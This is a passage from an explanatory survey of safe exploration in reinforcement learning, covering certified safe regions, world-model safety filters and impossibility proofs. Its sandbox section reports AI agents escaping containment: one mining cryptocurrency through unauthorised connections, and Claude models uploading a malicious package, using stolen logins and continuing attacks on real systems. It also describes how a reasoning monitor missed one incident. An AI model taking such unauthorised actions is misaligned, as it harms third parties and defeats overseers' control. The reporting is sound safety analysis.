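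The process ends in an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. Further trials inside the zone teach the agent nothing new, and any action outside it might lead to harm. This zone can be smaller than the one the agent could use if it knew the true model. Yang and colleagues also proved that once a zone is as large as its model allows, it can grow only if data from inside it rule out some outcomes outside it. This requires some form of continuity in the environment.

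SEE does not require that the agent be able to return to where it came from. A valley where a robot can stay safe forever can belong to a feasible zone even if the robot can't climb out. SEE can omit this requirement because it assumes that the experimenter can start the robot in any state. A rover on Mars would need the stricter test that Turchetta and colleagues use.

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated tasks, and no violations occurred. The final zone covered 100 percent of the true zone for pushing an object along a line, 52 percent for a pendulum, and 96 percent for a unicycle steering around an obstacle. The environments were noise-free and divided into grids, and at least for the line task, the experimenters built the initial lists around the true outcomes. The proof already rules out violations under those conditions, so the share of the true zone that SEE found is the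 more informative result.

### What the certificates depend on

All these methods need a safe place to start, and its size can determine whether exploration gets going. The line task had 6,355 state-action pairs. SEE found the whole zone when Yang and colleagues gave it the true outcomes of 39 pairs near the centre, but less than half a percent of it when they gave it 15.

The methods also need a smoothness constant, which limits how fast safety can change with distance. Suppose the designer sets it at 0.2 per metre when the true limit is 0.4. The method would still certify everything within 2 metres of the point with a safety of 0.6, but safety could fall to the threshold after 1 metre and to −0.2 after 2. The agent could therefore enter a dangerous area that the method had certified as safe.

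A cliff edge has the same effect even if the ground is smooth everywhere else. If the edge is 1 metre from the measured point, the certificate extends 1 metre beyond the edge. The designer could raise the constant to allow for this, but the higher value would apply to the whole map. If safety drops from 0.6 to 0 within 10 centimetres, the constant must be at least 6 per metre, and a safety of 0.6 then certifies less than 7 centimetres in any direction, even far from the cliff. With squares a metre wide, the agent could never leave its starting region. No finite constant can allow for a perfectly sharp edge. It may help to measure something else, such as the distance to the edge, which changes by at most 1 metre for each metre the agent moves.

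Setting the constant too high can stop exploration abruptly. In SEE's line task, where the true constant was 1.73, the method found the whole zone with an assumed value of 1.90 but only 1 percent of it with 2.00. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value, but an agent that doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

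In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how wrong assumptions affect SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends. SafeOpt tunes a machine's settings and tries only those it has certified as safe. Its error bars depend on a second measure of smoothness, the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The table shows how many of 10,000 simulated runs tried an unsafe setting. In the last two rows, the permitted failure rate was 1 percent, or about 100 runs.

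| Error bars | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 standard deviations, a common shortcut | 2,862 |
| Calculated with an RKHS norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated with the correct norm | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant was slightly cautious in these runs, so the violations came from the error bars. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers have no practical way to find a reliable upper limit for the RKHS norm of an unknown function. Their alternative, LoSBO, certifies a setting $x$ from a measurement $y$ at $x'$ if

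$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The true value at $x'$ is at least $y - E$, and on the way to $x$ it can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$, so $x$ is safe. A Gaussian process still chooses where to measure, but if it is wrong, the algorithm only wastes measurements.

LoSBO still needs $L$ and $E$. Fiedler and colleagues think engineers can often derive $L$ from physics or a good simulator. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that both numbers are unknown in practice, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. Estimating $L$ from trials on the machine is circular, because those trials must already be safe. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, also assumes smoothness. Some agents that can ask for help use the similarity between states to decide when to ask.

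CoLSAFE-MDP also assumes that measurement errors average out to zero and that large ones are rare. If a faulty sensor always reads 0.1 too high, more measurements only narrow the error bar around the wrong value. In the example with a smoothness constant of 0.2 per metre, this error can extend each certificate up to half a metre too far.

### Why more dimensions cost so much

SafeMDP, CoLSAFE-MDP and the tested version of SEE all go through a list of separate states. If each measurement of a robot's state can take ten values, two measurements give 100 states. A robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs 12 measurements, which give a trillion states. SEE's computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so doubling the pairs multiplies the time by eight. SEE was tested on three tasks, which had only two or three dimensions.

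The region known to be safe can grow slowly, even in two dimensions. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the certified region of a simulated process grew by about 28 percent over twelve rounds, without any violations.

One way to avoid the full grid is to search along one line at a time. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* to tune up to 40 settings of the Swiss Free Electron Laser within its safety limits. But an operator can change a laser's settings directly, whereas a robot has to travel through the states in between and may be unable to return.

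*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on a way back to safety but certifies only a small base region, where a simple controller can hold the system indefinitely. A state outside the base counts as safe if a learned policy can return the system to the base within a fixed time without breaking a constraint on the way. Better training can therefore enlarge the usable region without a certificate for every state in it.

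## Can the agent make its mistakes where they do no harm?

A certified region grows only as fast as the agent can take real measurements. Practice in a world model is faster and does no damage, since a robot can drive off a predicted cliff a thousand times before it moves in the real world. The latent safety filters for the bag of sweets and the Jenga tower used world models to guard an existing task policy. An agent can also learn the task itself in a world model and have most of its accidents there.

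### The practice loop

Learning in a world model repeats three steps:

1. The agent fits the model to everything it has recorded in the real environment.
2. It practises in the model, trying out actions and improving its policy from the predicted results.
3. It acts in the real environment where it can rely on the model, and adds the results to its records.

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991 already combined real and predicted experience. The condition in step 3, that the agent can rely on the model, is hard to meet. A learned model has errors, and an agent that practises in it tends to learn to exploit them. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can cut across a corner of the cliff, the robot learns to prefer that shortcut because it looks like the best route. Errors also add up over a long prediction. A model that gets the robot's heading wrong by one degree is 17 centimetres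 out after 10 metres and 1.7 metres out after 100.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, had the agent predict a short way ahead and penalised every predicted run that reached an unsafe state. A designer can calculate how large the penalty must be. Suppose that once a failure has become unavoidable, it happens within $H$ steps. Suppose also that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a failed agent receives $-C$ at every step from then on. A run that fails then scores less than any safe run if

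$$C > \frac{1}{\gamma^H} - 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 50$, $C$ must be above 0.65, equivalent to a single penalty of about 65 at the moment of failure. But if the model does not predict the accident, the agent never receives the penalty. Three methods from 2026 therefore limit what the agent may do where the model's predictions are uncertain.

### A cautious policy in reserve

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that stays within the cost budget but does the task poorly. This policy can come from recorded data or from a simulator that doesn't quite match reality. A second policy looks for better ways to do the task, and the cautious policy takes over when the second might exceed the budget.

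To decide when that is, SOOPER estimates what the rest of the episode would cost if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the cautious policy:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\sigma(s_k,a_k)\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the ordinary cost and $\sigma$ is the epistemic uncertainty, which SOOPER measures by how much several neural networks' predictions of the next state differ. The multiplier $\lambda$ turns uncertainty into extra cost. If the model predicts a cost of 3 and the uncertainty adds 2, the pessimistic estimate is 5.

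At step $t$, the exploring policy may act only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $d$ is the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the pessimistic remaining cost is 5, with both costs already discounted. The total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. If more data later reduce the uncertainty penalty from 2 to 0.5, the total in the same situation is 9.5 and the exploring policy may continue. The agent gains freedom as its model improves, and nobody has to draw a map of safe states.

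Like Zhang and colleagues' safety critic, the estimate assumes that the backup policy acts next. Unlike a critic with a fixed threshold, SOOPER's rule becomes stricter as the agent uses up its budget. Discounting loosens the rule as the episode goes on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a remaining cost of 8.3 counts as only 5 when the agent is 50 steps in.

### Why practice runs end at the handover

The exploring policy has no cost limit in the world model, but each practice run ends at the point where the cautious policy would take over in reality. The run then receives a final reward, a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there.

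Suppose a car that cuts close to an obstacle has earned 4 points at the handover, and the cautious policy would earn another 3, so the run scores 7. If a different route earns 9 without a handover, the agent learns to take that route. If practice runs continued past the handover, the close route might score 12, because the agent would count rewards that it could never collect in reality. It would then keep proposing the close route. Recovery RL solved this problem by relabelling.

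Wendl and colleagues tested a version without early endings on two tasks, a simulated race car and a cart that has to swing a pole upright. Safety costs stayed high in that version, but with early endings they fell and the agent relied on the cautious policy less and less. The final reward also means the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for handovers, since the cautious policy's expected reward determines it.

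During practice, the agent also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. This uncertainty therefore raises both the estimated cost that SOOPER uses to decide on a handover and the reward that it uses to plan exploration. The agent seeks out unfamiliar places, but only those from which the cautious policy can still keep it within the budget. If the bonus is too small, the agent explores too little to enlarge its options, and if the bonus is too large, it spends its episodes exploring instead of doing the task.

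### What the safety theorem assumes

According to Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent from one step to the next.
- The dynamics, reward, cost and uncertainty change gradually, at rates the designer knows.
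- The designer knows an upper limit for the RKHS norm of the true dynamics, the measure of smoothness that SafeOpt also needs.
- The cautious policy keeps within the budget under every model that is consistent with the initial knowledge, and from any state it costs no more than the best safe policy.

The true dynamics must also lie within the model's error bars. The last item in the list is the most demanding for the designer, who must supply a safe policy before learning starts.

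The theorem also gives a value for the multiplier $\lambda$, which can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, costs of at most 1 per step, four state measurements, noise of 0.1 and error bars of two standard deviations, $\lambda$ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then use more than half of a budget of 10. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues varied $\lambda$ like any other setting. Higher values kept the cart within its limit more reliably but reduced its performance.

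The handover rule suits costs that build up gradually better than rare accidents, because it adds up the costs that have occurred but not the risks that the agent took without being harmed. Suppose a crash costs 1, the budget is 0.01 and each exploratory step has a 0.9 percent chance of a crash, while the cautious policy never crashes. Every step passes the check until the crash. Even with a perfect model and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted cost is about 0.47, far above the budget. This suggests that the theorem needs a further condition when accidents happen by chance.

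A second theorem concerns regret, the shortfall of the agent's total reward compared with that of a reference policy, here the best safe one. Over $N$ episodes, regret grows no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most that the data could reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Methods that first explore and only then learn the task usually guarantee a good final policy but say nothing about how badly the agent performs before that.

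### From a simulator to a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks against two standard constrained learners and SAILR, the intervention method of Wagener and colleagues. All the methods started from the same cautious policies, which came from simulators with slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of a different length or a car model that ignored how the tyres grip the ground. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that did the same. It also stayed within the limit on a version of the pole task with camera images as input.

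The cautious policy both protects the agent and helps it learn. In one Safety Gym test, the agent had to reach a target half the size of the one its cautious policy had learned to reach. An agent that started from that policy but used a simple braking rule as its backup stayed safe and learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even when they had the cautious policy as a backup.

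In a physical test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a point behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward. Touching a tyre counted toward that limit by an amount that depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could brush against tyres and still stay within it. The experiment also worked with a cautious policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator.

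SOOPER requires someone to put the car back at the start after each episode. Wendl and colleagues say that learning without these resets is an open problem.

### A filter that learns from predicted failures

A safe policy may not be available. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a safety filter trained entirely inside the world model. The method, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and some initial data.

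The filter earns 1 for every predicted step that is both safe and familiar to the model. The run ends if the agent fails or enters a situation where the model is too uncertain, and the filter then receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$, or −100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the run ends after $T$ steps, the total is

$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

A value of 0 therefore means that failure is about 69 steps away, and a value of 50 means about 138 steps. Seo and colleagues' filter also treated unfamiliar situations as failures, but it relied on a fixed world model. Dyna-SAuR keeps collecting data, so the familiar region can grow.

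At each step, the filter divides the possible actions into an allowed side and a forbidden side. It does this with a vector $u$ of length at most 1, which points towards the allowed side and is longer when the filter is stricter. An action $a$ is allowed if

$$w^\top a \ge (2\lVert u\rVert_2 - 1)\,\lVert w\rVert_1, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2}.$$

For a cart that can apply any force from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), a filter with $u = 0.75$ allows only forces of 0.5 or more. If the control policy proposes 0.2, the filter applies 0.5, the closest allowed force. With $u = 0.25$, the filter allows any force of −0.5 or more, so it leaves 0.2 unchanged. Training includes a small penalty on the length of $u$, because a filter that forbids nearly everything could be safe but useless.

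Each round of Dyna-SAuR has three stages:

1. The world model learns from all the real data so far.
2. A new filter practises in the model until its runs stop getting longer.
3. A new control policy learns the task behind this filter, both in the model and in 40,000 real steps.

Because the next control policy's behaviour can't be known in advance, the filter practises against the previous policy with added noise and against purely random actions. Many practice runs start shortly before an earlier predicted failure, where the filter has most to learn. Removing these starting points increased the number of real failures.

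### Two orders of magnitude fewer failures

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten repetitions each. In CartPole, a cart had to reach a goal position without letting its pole tip too far. In Walker, a two-legged robot with six joints had to walk as fast as possible without falling. They compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods:

- PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained learner.
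- DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by direct interaction with the environment.
- Infoprop-Dyna, which learns in a world model but ignores safety.

Dyna-SAuR failed at most once on CartPole, and on both CartPole and Walker it had at most a hundredth as many failures as any other method. Eisele and colleagues published the other failure totals only as curves on a logarithmic scale. Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the three safety methods on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker, but Infoprop-Dyna earned more on both tasks.

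The failure counts exclude failures that happened while the initial data was collected. For CartPole, this data was 30,000 steps from a controller that balanced the pole, with a random action at every second step. Walker needed 4 million steps from a partly trained walking agent, which would take a real robot about 11 hours to collect at 100 steps per second. The comparison was fair in that the other methods had the same amount of data or pre-training before the count began, but a real robot would still be damaged by falls while collecting the data.

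The familiar region grew a great deal on CartPole, where the goal was far from the initial data. On Walker it grew less, and the robot's speed hardly improved after the early rounds. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited in how efficiently it can expand the region in systems with many measurements. They also do not prove that the learned filter will be safe, so the evidence for Dyna-SAuR is these two experiments.

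### Checking the plan against several models

SOOPER predicts one future and adds a penalty for uncertainty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL; Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws several models that are all consistent with the data and requires a policy to stay within the cost limit in every one. Suppose the limit is 10 and five models predict costs of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 13 for a policy. The average is 6.6, so an agent that relied on the average would accept the policy. SBSRL rejects it because the fifth prediction is over the limit.

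The guarantee depends on at least one of the sampled models being close to the truth. If a single sample has a chance $q$ of being close enough, the number of samples needed for a failure probability of at most $\delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2 + \phi\right)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state measurements, $B$ limits how far the dynamics can differ from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the closeness requirement gets stricter. With $B = 1$, $\phi = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one state measurement requires 54 samples and four require about 100,000. SBSRL also lowers the cost limit slightly to allow for the remaining gap between the closest sample and reality.

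Vignola and colleagues proved that under these conditions every policy the agent tries stays within the limit on average, with high probability. The proof applies when a Gaussian process models the dynamics. They acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, and used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes. The main experiments also used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover. In a separate comparison, neither this method nor the one from the proof led to a violation.

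SBSRL also sets a minimum amount of uncertainty that each episode should encounter, whereas SOOPER uses an uncertainty bonus that needs tuning. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this minimum, the agent follows that policy. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets the minimum any longer. On a pendulum task, this approach led to a good policy sooner than spending the first three or five episodes purely on exploration.

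On the pendulum and on a cart with a pole, SBSRL kept within the cost limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. The researchers repeated the race-car test with five neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, a change the theorem does not cover. After training on 25,000 recorded steps, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit over 75 episodes. The version that checked only the average model had higher costs. There were only three repetitions, and the limit again allowed minor contact with the tyres.

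### Practice on real computers

A car crash in a world model changes only numbers in a computer's memory. Language-model agents, which write commands for a computer to run, usually practise in a sandbox instead. A sandbox is a computer, or part of one, that is closed off from other systems. The commands really run there, so practice is harmless only as long as the sandbox contains their effects.

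*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes a large sandbox system for training such agents, reports that agents sometimes damaged the system they were running on. In one case, an agent's search through the machine's files triggered a bug that crashed the core of the operating system. In another, an agent was supposed to attack a separate machine as an exercise, but its commands ran in its own sandbox and caused a similar crash. Such damage can disrupt other tasks on the same infrastructure.

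An agent called ROME had effects outside its sandbox during training. According to its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred over several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

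The logs showed that the agent itself had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside server and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them. The report describes the actions as side effects of using tools under reinforcement learning, but it does not identify what in the training caused them.

A reward for passing a task's tests does not discourage such actions, just as a reward for deliveries does not discourage a robot from scratching a wall. The first warning in the ROME case came from the firewall, not the training curves. The team then built training data on safe behaviour, including staying within set boundaries and not taking irreversible actions without permission.

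### Models told they were in a simulation

Tests can fail in the same way as training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

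In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account, reports that the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into more of the company's systems.

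That earlier account, from July, attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up. The models had been told that nothing was real, so they treated the systems they found as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had decided this explanation was too generous. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of the model saw the same results without the history, they were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

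Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns of that episode.

SOOPER's software separates practice from reality by sending practice steps to the world model and real steps to the car's motors. A language-model agent writes the same kind of command in both cases. In these tests, the model had to work out whether its actions were real from its instructions and from what it saw, and the instructions were wrong. An agent that takes more risks when told that nothing is real becomes dangerous if that statement is false.

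Testing whether a newer model would do better is also hard, because a safe test has to be a simulation. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

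Anthropic also searched about 481 million records, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. The four incidents are therefore evidence about tests, not training. But one of them happened in January and came to light in August, which shows that a sandbox failure can go unnoticed for months.

Closing the connection would have prevented these four incidents, but not every failure has that cause. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

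A separate safety check can stop an agent when the sandbox fails, just as a safety filter can stop a robot. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. A different monitor, which reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

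## What can no agent guarantee in an unknown environment?

All the methods described so far start with some information about danger, whether from accidents, a simulator, a region known to be safe, or a cautious policy. Several proofs show that an agent without such information cannot guarantee both safety and good performance, however well it learns.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which.

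Suppose Heaven gives 1 point per step and Hell gives none. An algorithm goes left with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, it loses $(1-p)T$ points on average if Heaven is on the left, and $pT$ points if Heaven is on the right. At least one of these losses is $T/2$ or more, so over 1,000 steps every algorithm loses at least 500 points on average in one of the two worlds. A better learning method would not help, because the agent makes its only important choice before it has any data.

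The agent's regret, its shortfall compared with a reference policy, is linear here, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Most algorithms with guarantees aim for sublinear regret, where the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The agent cannot achieve this by refusing to choose either. If staying where it is earns 0.4 points per step, an agent that does so avoids Hell but loses 0.6 points per step compared with Heaven.

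According to Plaut and colleagues, most researchers avoid the problem by assuming ergodicity or regular resets, so that the agent can recover from any error. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy guaranteed to be safe. A few let the agent ask for help.

### When the agent may do nothing

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round, the agent sees an input $x$ and either follows the policy or takes the safe option of abstaining, which earns a reward of 0. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive at the origin, which represents a fully familiar input, and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Inputs further from the origin are further out of distribution.

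Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input lies 1,000 units from the origin, and $L$ is 1. In one possible world, the policy earns 1 on every input, and in another it earns $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, which is −999 for these inputs. An agent that abstains gets 0 in both worlds, so abstaining can't help it learn which world it is in. It misses 1,000 points in the good world if it always abstains, but loses 999 points in the bad one if it follows the policy even once. If the two worlds are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least 499.5.

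In this proof, the damage from a single mistake grows with the number of rounds. If a mistake could never lower the agent's score by more than 10 points, the agent could try its policy a few times, and the loss would hardly matter over enough rounds.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret when inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution. It always abstains outside a trusted region around the origin, and this region is larger when there are more rounds. It divides the region into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until it learns from the results that doing so is harmful. The agent still makes some harmful mistakes to learn, but the size of the region limits how bad they can be. Caution about unfamiliar inputs is essential here because, if extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the origin infinite, an agent that always follows its policy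 in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

### An agent that must try everything

A weaker standard than sublinear regret forgives past mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. The value $V^\pi(h_t)$ is the agent's expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*(h_t)$ is the same quantity under the best policy. In the weak version, only the average over time of the gap between $V^*(h_t)$ and $V^\pi(h_t)$ has to vanish, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

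An agent in a trap counts as optimal by this definition, because both values are measured from the agent's present situation. If the cliff robot is wrecked at the bottom, no policy could get any reward from there, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter noted this themselves, and it seemed to them unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that meeting even this forgiving standard is dangerous. They consider an agent that is sure to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate. They also assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, though the agent may still receive the maximum reward from time to time. They call this assumption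 No Heaven.

Suppose a factory robot has pressed an unlabelled red button 20 times and gained nothing. Everything it has seen is consistent with a world in which the 21st press brings the maximum reward forever. If the robot never presses the button again, it can't tell that world from the real one, so it behaves the same way in both. In that world, its reward then stays well below the optimum forever, because under the No Heaven assumption nothing else it does brings near-maximal reward.

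A program could simulate that world, so an asymptotically optimal robot must do well in it, which requires pressing the button a 21st time. By the same argument, it must press a 22nd time, and so on without end. This argument applies to any course of action a program could specify, starting from any recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up.

Now suppose that each press has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot. Its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is at most about 0.004 percent, and if the presses never stop, it is certain to be destroyed.

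The robot can survive only if the opportunities run out, for example because someone removes the button. The theorem is therefore that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops being in recognisable situations where it could cause the event with some fixed minimum probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction becomes inaccessible, because an advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself must have lost much of its normal capacity to act. For weak asymptotic optimality, the opportunities may continue, but they can't keep taking up a fixed share of the agent's time.

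### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers agents that researchers have already designed, at least in theory. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with a deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. A later agent called Inq meets that standard under ordinary discounting. It explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. According to Cohen and colleagues, Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

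The result applies in the limit of infinite time and gives no estimate of when the destruction will happen. If each press carried a one-in-a-billion risk, the robot would probably wear out first.

The theorem also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. If a designer builds in the assumption that the red button never brings a permanent reward, the robot no longer has to keep pressing it. But the robot has no guarantee of doing well if the designer is wrong.

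An agent can also stop exploring because it considers such worlds improbable. This can happen to AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that gives every computable environment some probability. Cohen and colleagues explain why with a simpler agent that has two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the second action will never pay, and a probability of one quarter that it pays from the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the first action is worth 0.5. Trying the second action once at the start, and keeping to it only if it pays, is worth more:

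$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.59$$

Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will never give a reward is now about 99 percent, and another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. If the action begins to give rewards at step 500, the agent will keep getting a reward of 0.5 when it could get 1, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring like this. They propose an alternative agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

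### Safe in every round

In constrained problems, which put a limit on a separate cost, any algorithm that is safe in every round with high probability has, in general, linear regret. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that it holds even for simple bandits, which have a single state and in which the agent chooses repeatedly among the same actions.

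Suppose a machine has two settings, and its expected cost must not exceed 0.5 in any round. The agent knows that setting A costs exactly 0.5 on average. Setting B earns more, but its average cost might be either 0.4 or 0.6. If it is 0.6, choosing B with any probability above zero breaks the limit. The agent can't rule this out without trying B, so it has to use A forever. If B's average cost is 0.4, the agent misses out on B's extra reward in every round.

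The agent can learn if A costs only 0.3. Even if B has the highest possible cost of 1, the agent can choose B with probability $p$ as long as

$$0.3(1-p) + p \le 0.5,$$

which allows it to use B in about 29 percent of rounds. These trials give it a better estimate of B's cost, and if the estimate is low enough, it can use B more often. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm mixes a known safe policy with a more ambitious one in this way.

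Bernasconi and colleagues proved that the regret over $T$ rounds is then of order $\sqrt{T}/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the margin by which the known strategy stays below the limit. Ignoring constant factors, the regret over 10,000 rounds is 500 for a margin of 0.2 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01. The larger figure guarantees nothing if each round is worth at most one point.

A less strict limit requires less knowledge. Stradi and colleagues achieve sublinear regret in each of the following cases:

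| What holds at the start | Total violation over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limit, but the agent does not know one | Grows more slowly than $T$ |
| Some policy meets the limit with a margin, but the agent does not know one | Stays below a constant |
| The agent knows a policy with a margin, and its costs | Zero, with high probability |

In the second case, the agent spends a fixed number of episodes finding a policy that meets the limit with a margin, and it may break the limit during those episodes. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) still treats additional assumptions as necessary for safety in every round.

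Stradi and colleagues think the knowledge in the third case is usually available, because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. For example, a program that bids for advertising space can stop bidding. But the cart and the drone in Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' experiments failed if they did nothing.

Zero violation still allows crashes here, because the limit applies to expected cost. If the limit is 0.01 crashes per round and setting A never causes a crash, the agent may try setting B in 1 percent of rounds, even if B always causes one. Liaw and Plaut note that methods of this kind need a known margin and a bound on the violation in each step, which together let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. This approach is of little use if the first crash destroys the robot.

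### A safe start that teaches nothing

A known safe action doesn't help if the agent can't learn anything from it. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives an example in which a robot's action is a vector $a$, such as a step across a floor. A step is safe if $f^\top a \le 0$ for an unknown vector $f$. The robot knows only that standing still, $a = 0$, is safe. But $f^\top 0 = 0$ for every $f$, so standing still reveals nothing about $f$, however often the robot does it. Every other step would be unsafe for some possible $f$, so the robot can never move.

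Sridharan and Yoo proved a general version of this. Suppose the agent knows exactly how safe each action in a set is, but every action outside the set would be unsafe under some constraint that fits this knowledge. The agent then has to stay within the set. If the best action in the set earns 0.2 less per round than the best safe action overall, the agent's regret is at least 200 after 1,000 rounds.

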